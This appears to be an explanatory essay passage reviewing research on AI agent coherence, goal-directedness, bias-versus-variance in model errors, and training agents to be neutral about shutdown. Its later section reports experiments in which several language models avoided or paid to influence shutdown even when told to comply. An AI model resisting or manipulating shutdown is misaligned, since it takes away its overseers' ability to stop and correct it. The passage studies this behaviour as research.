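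An agent can act against its stated preferences and still be coherent. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) let AI agents explore several themes and found that offering rewards disrupted their stated preferences. An agent that likes one theme best can sensibly visit another if someone pays it. But the study also describes an agent that sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left. To infer preferences from such behaviour, we would need to know what the agent believed about its balance.

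### Measuring a policy directly

If we know what a policy is supposed to achieve, we can measure its coherence without asking for preferences. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) studies agents made by asking a predictive model which actions usually come before success. Its example is a mountain race with two routes that each fork. On the ridge route, one branch leads to a fast finish and the other into a chasm. On the forest route, both branches lead to a slow finish. A fast finish always counts as a success, and a slow finish counts as one with probability 3/4.

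Suppose the predictive model was trained on runners who chose at random. Half of those on the ridge succeeded, and three-quarters of those in the forest. An agent that imitates the successful runners will take the ridge 40% of the time and the forest 60%. But no successful runner went into the chasm, so the agent won't either, and it would always succeed on the ridge. It takes the ridge less often because it hasn't taken its own later choices into account.

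Karwowski and Douglas define incoherence by comparing what an agent does with what its own chances of success recommend. In one version, the recommended probability of each action is proportional to the agent's chance of success after taking it. Here the chances are 1 and 3/4, so the recommendation is to take the ridge 4/7 of the time, or about 57%. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

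0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.571) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.429) ≈ 0.06

The later forks add nothing to the measure because the agent already follows the recommendation there. In general, the measure sums these divergences over every step, weighting each situation by how often the agent reaches it.

A policy can have zero incoherence without being optimal. An agent that took the ridge 57% of the time would have zero incoherence, though it would do better to take the ridge every time.

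Retraining the agent on its own successful runs improves it. In this example, the probability of taking the ridge rises from 40% to 47% after one more round, 54% after another, and about 90% by the tenth round, counting from the first. Karwowski and Douglas prove that such retraining never reduces the average return. If the original model gave every action a nonzero probability, the policy approaches an optimal one as retraining continues. Incoherence disappears in the limit if we also make the standard stricter until only the best actions meet it. In 140 small random environments, policies usually became more coherent as their returns rose.

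This tests whether a policy is coherent. The theorem also describes how training can remove a fault without correcting any preferences, because the goal stays fixed. But the experiments used small artificial environments, not language models, and we have to know the goal to use the measure.

An earlier proposal, by Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, doesn't require this. They compare how likely a policy would be if someone had optimized it for a randomly chosen goal with how likely it would be if someone had picked it at random:

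G(π) = P(π, given a random goal) / P(π, given a random policy)

Suppose the traveller can move freely between her three cities and values each day according to where she spends it. A policy specifies the next city for each city she might be in, so there are 27 policies. The best policy is to go to the city she values most and stay there. If we choose the values of the cities at random, "Always go to Berkeley" is therefore the best policy with probability 1/3. Its probability under a random policy is 1/27, so the ratio is 9. "Stay wherever you are" has a ratio of 0, in line with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem.

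Xu and Rivera trained a program to recognize such policies in 10,000 random environments. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less often. They also tried the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, where their program could tell whether a model had learned from errors on one token per text or on every token. That experiment detects a difference in training, so it doesn't test whether the models have coherent preferences or a coherent policy.

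### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail in a consistent way, as they would if they were pursuing the wrong goal. They divide a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16. Both have a mean squared error of 16. The researchers measure incoherence as the share of this error that comes from variance, which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

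The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually sampling at least 30 answers to each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer answers were also less consistent than shorter answers to the same question, although about as accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain the result.

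Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were about as consistent or less so. In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

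Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. However, they measure the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. If a model's squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2, the model has become more reliable, yet the share from variance has risen from 40% to 67%. The share could also fall if developers trained models on a badly chosen objective, because the resulting errors would be systematic. Averaging several answers also reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

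The study is evidence against the view that current AI systems reliably pursue one goal through a long task. It doesn't test coherence in the sense of the theorems, because a model could consistently follow a dominated policy, and an agent that tosses a coin may be following a good one.

### Training an agent to have gaps

Experiments on shutdown also show how much a model's behaviour can depend on context. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These experiments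 describe the models' policies but don't test whether those policies are coherent, since a model that avoids shutdown may be following orders to finish its task.

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. He sets out the theory in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). Thornley, Roman and colleagues reported the first experiments in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using simple agents that collected coins on a grid and could change how long a run lasted.

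The training method gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a run length within a series. Suppose the best result for any length earns 1 and each repetition halves the reward. Two short runs then earn at most 1.5, while a short run and a long one can earn 2. An agent that can't remember its earlier runs can't deliberately alternate, so it does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can.

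Agents receive two scores, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent chooses among run lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length.

Choosing at random could be a sign of indifference, but an indifferent agent would always choose the long run if we added a coin to that run. These agents should still choose at random, because the training scores each run against the best possible result for its length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* defines preferences by behaviour, so it counts this as a lack of preference.

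Over the whole series, though, the best policy maximizes an ordinary numerical reward, so expected utility theory describes the agent if we treat the series as one decision. An observer who looks at single runs will find preferential gaps. Both descriptions are correct, but whether the agent resists shutdown during a run depends on the preferences it shows in single runs.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. On new grids, the networks were 11% or 18% more useful than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. In a test unlike their training, the language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues report that before training, the average probability of doing so was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Training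 cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. It also cut the share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice from more than half to almost none.

These experiments test whether training can produce a particular kind of policy. They also answer a practical objection to preferential gaps by showing, at least for small models and simple tasks, that an agent can have such gaps and still work well within each run. But the language models hadn't fully learned the intended policy. Qwen still had a 30% chance, on average, of paying for a change in shutdown time, whereas an agent that preferred not to pay would never do so.

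Neutrality can also reduce how much an agent achieves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that an agent may often do more good by running for longer. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long run, while a perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average. Both can still have the highest possible usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. The loss has no upper limit, since the long run could offer any number of coins. It arises when the agent controls how long it runs. If its developers fix the length, a neutral agent has the same reason as an ordinary one to collect every coin it can.
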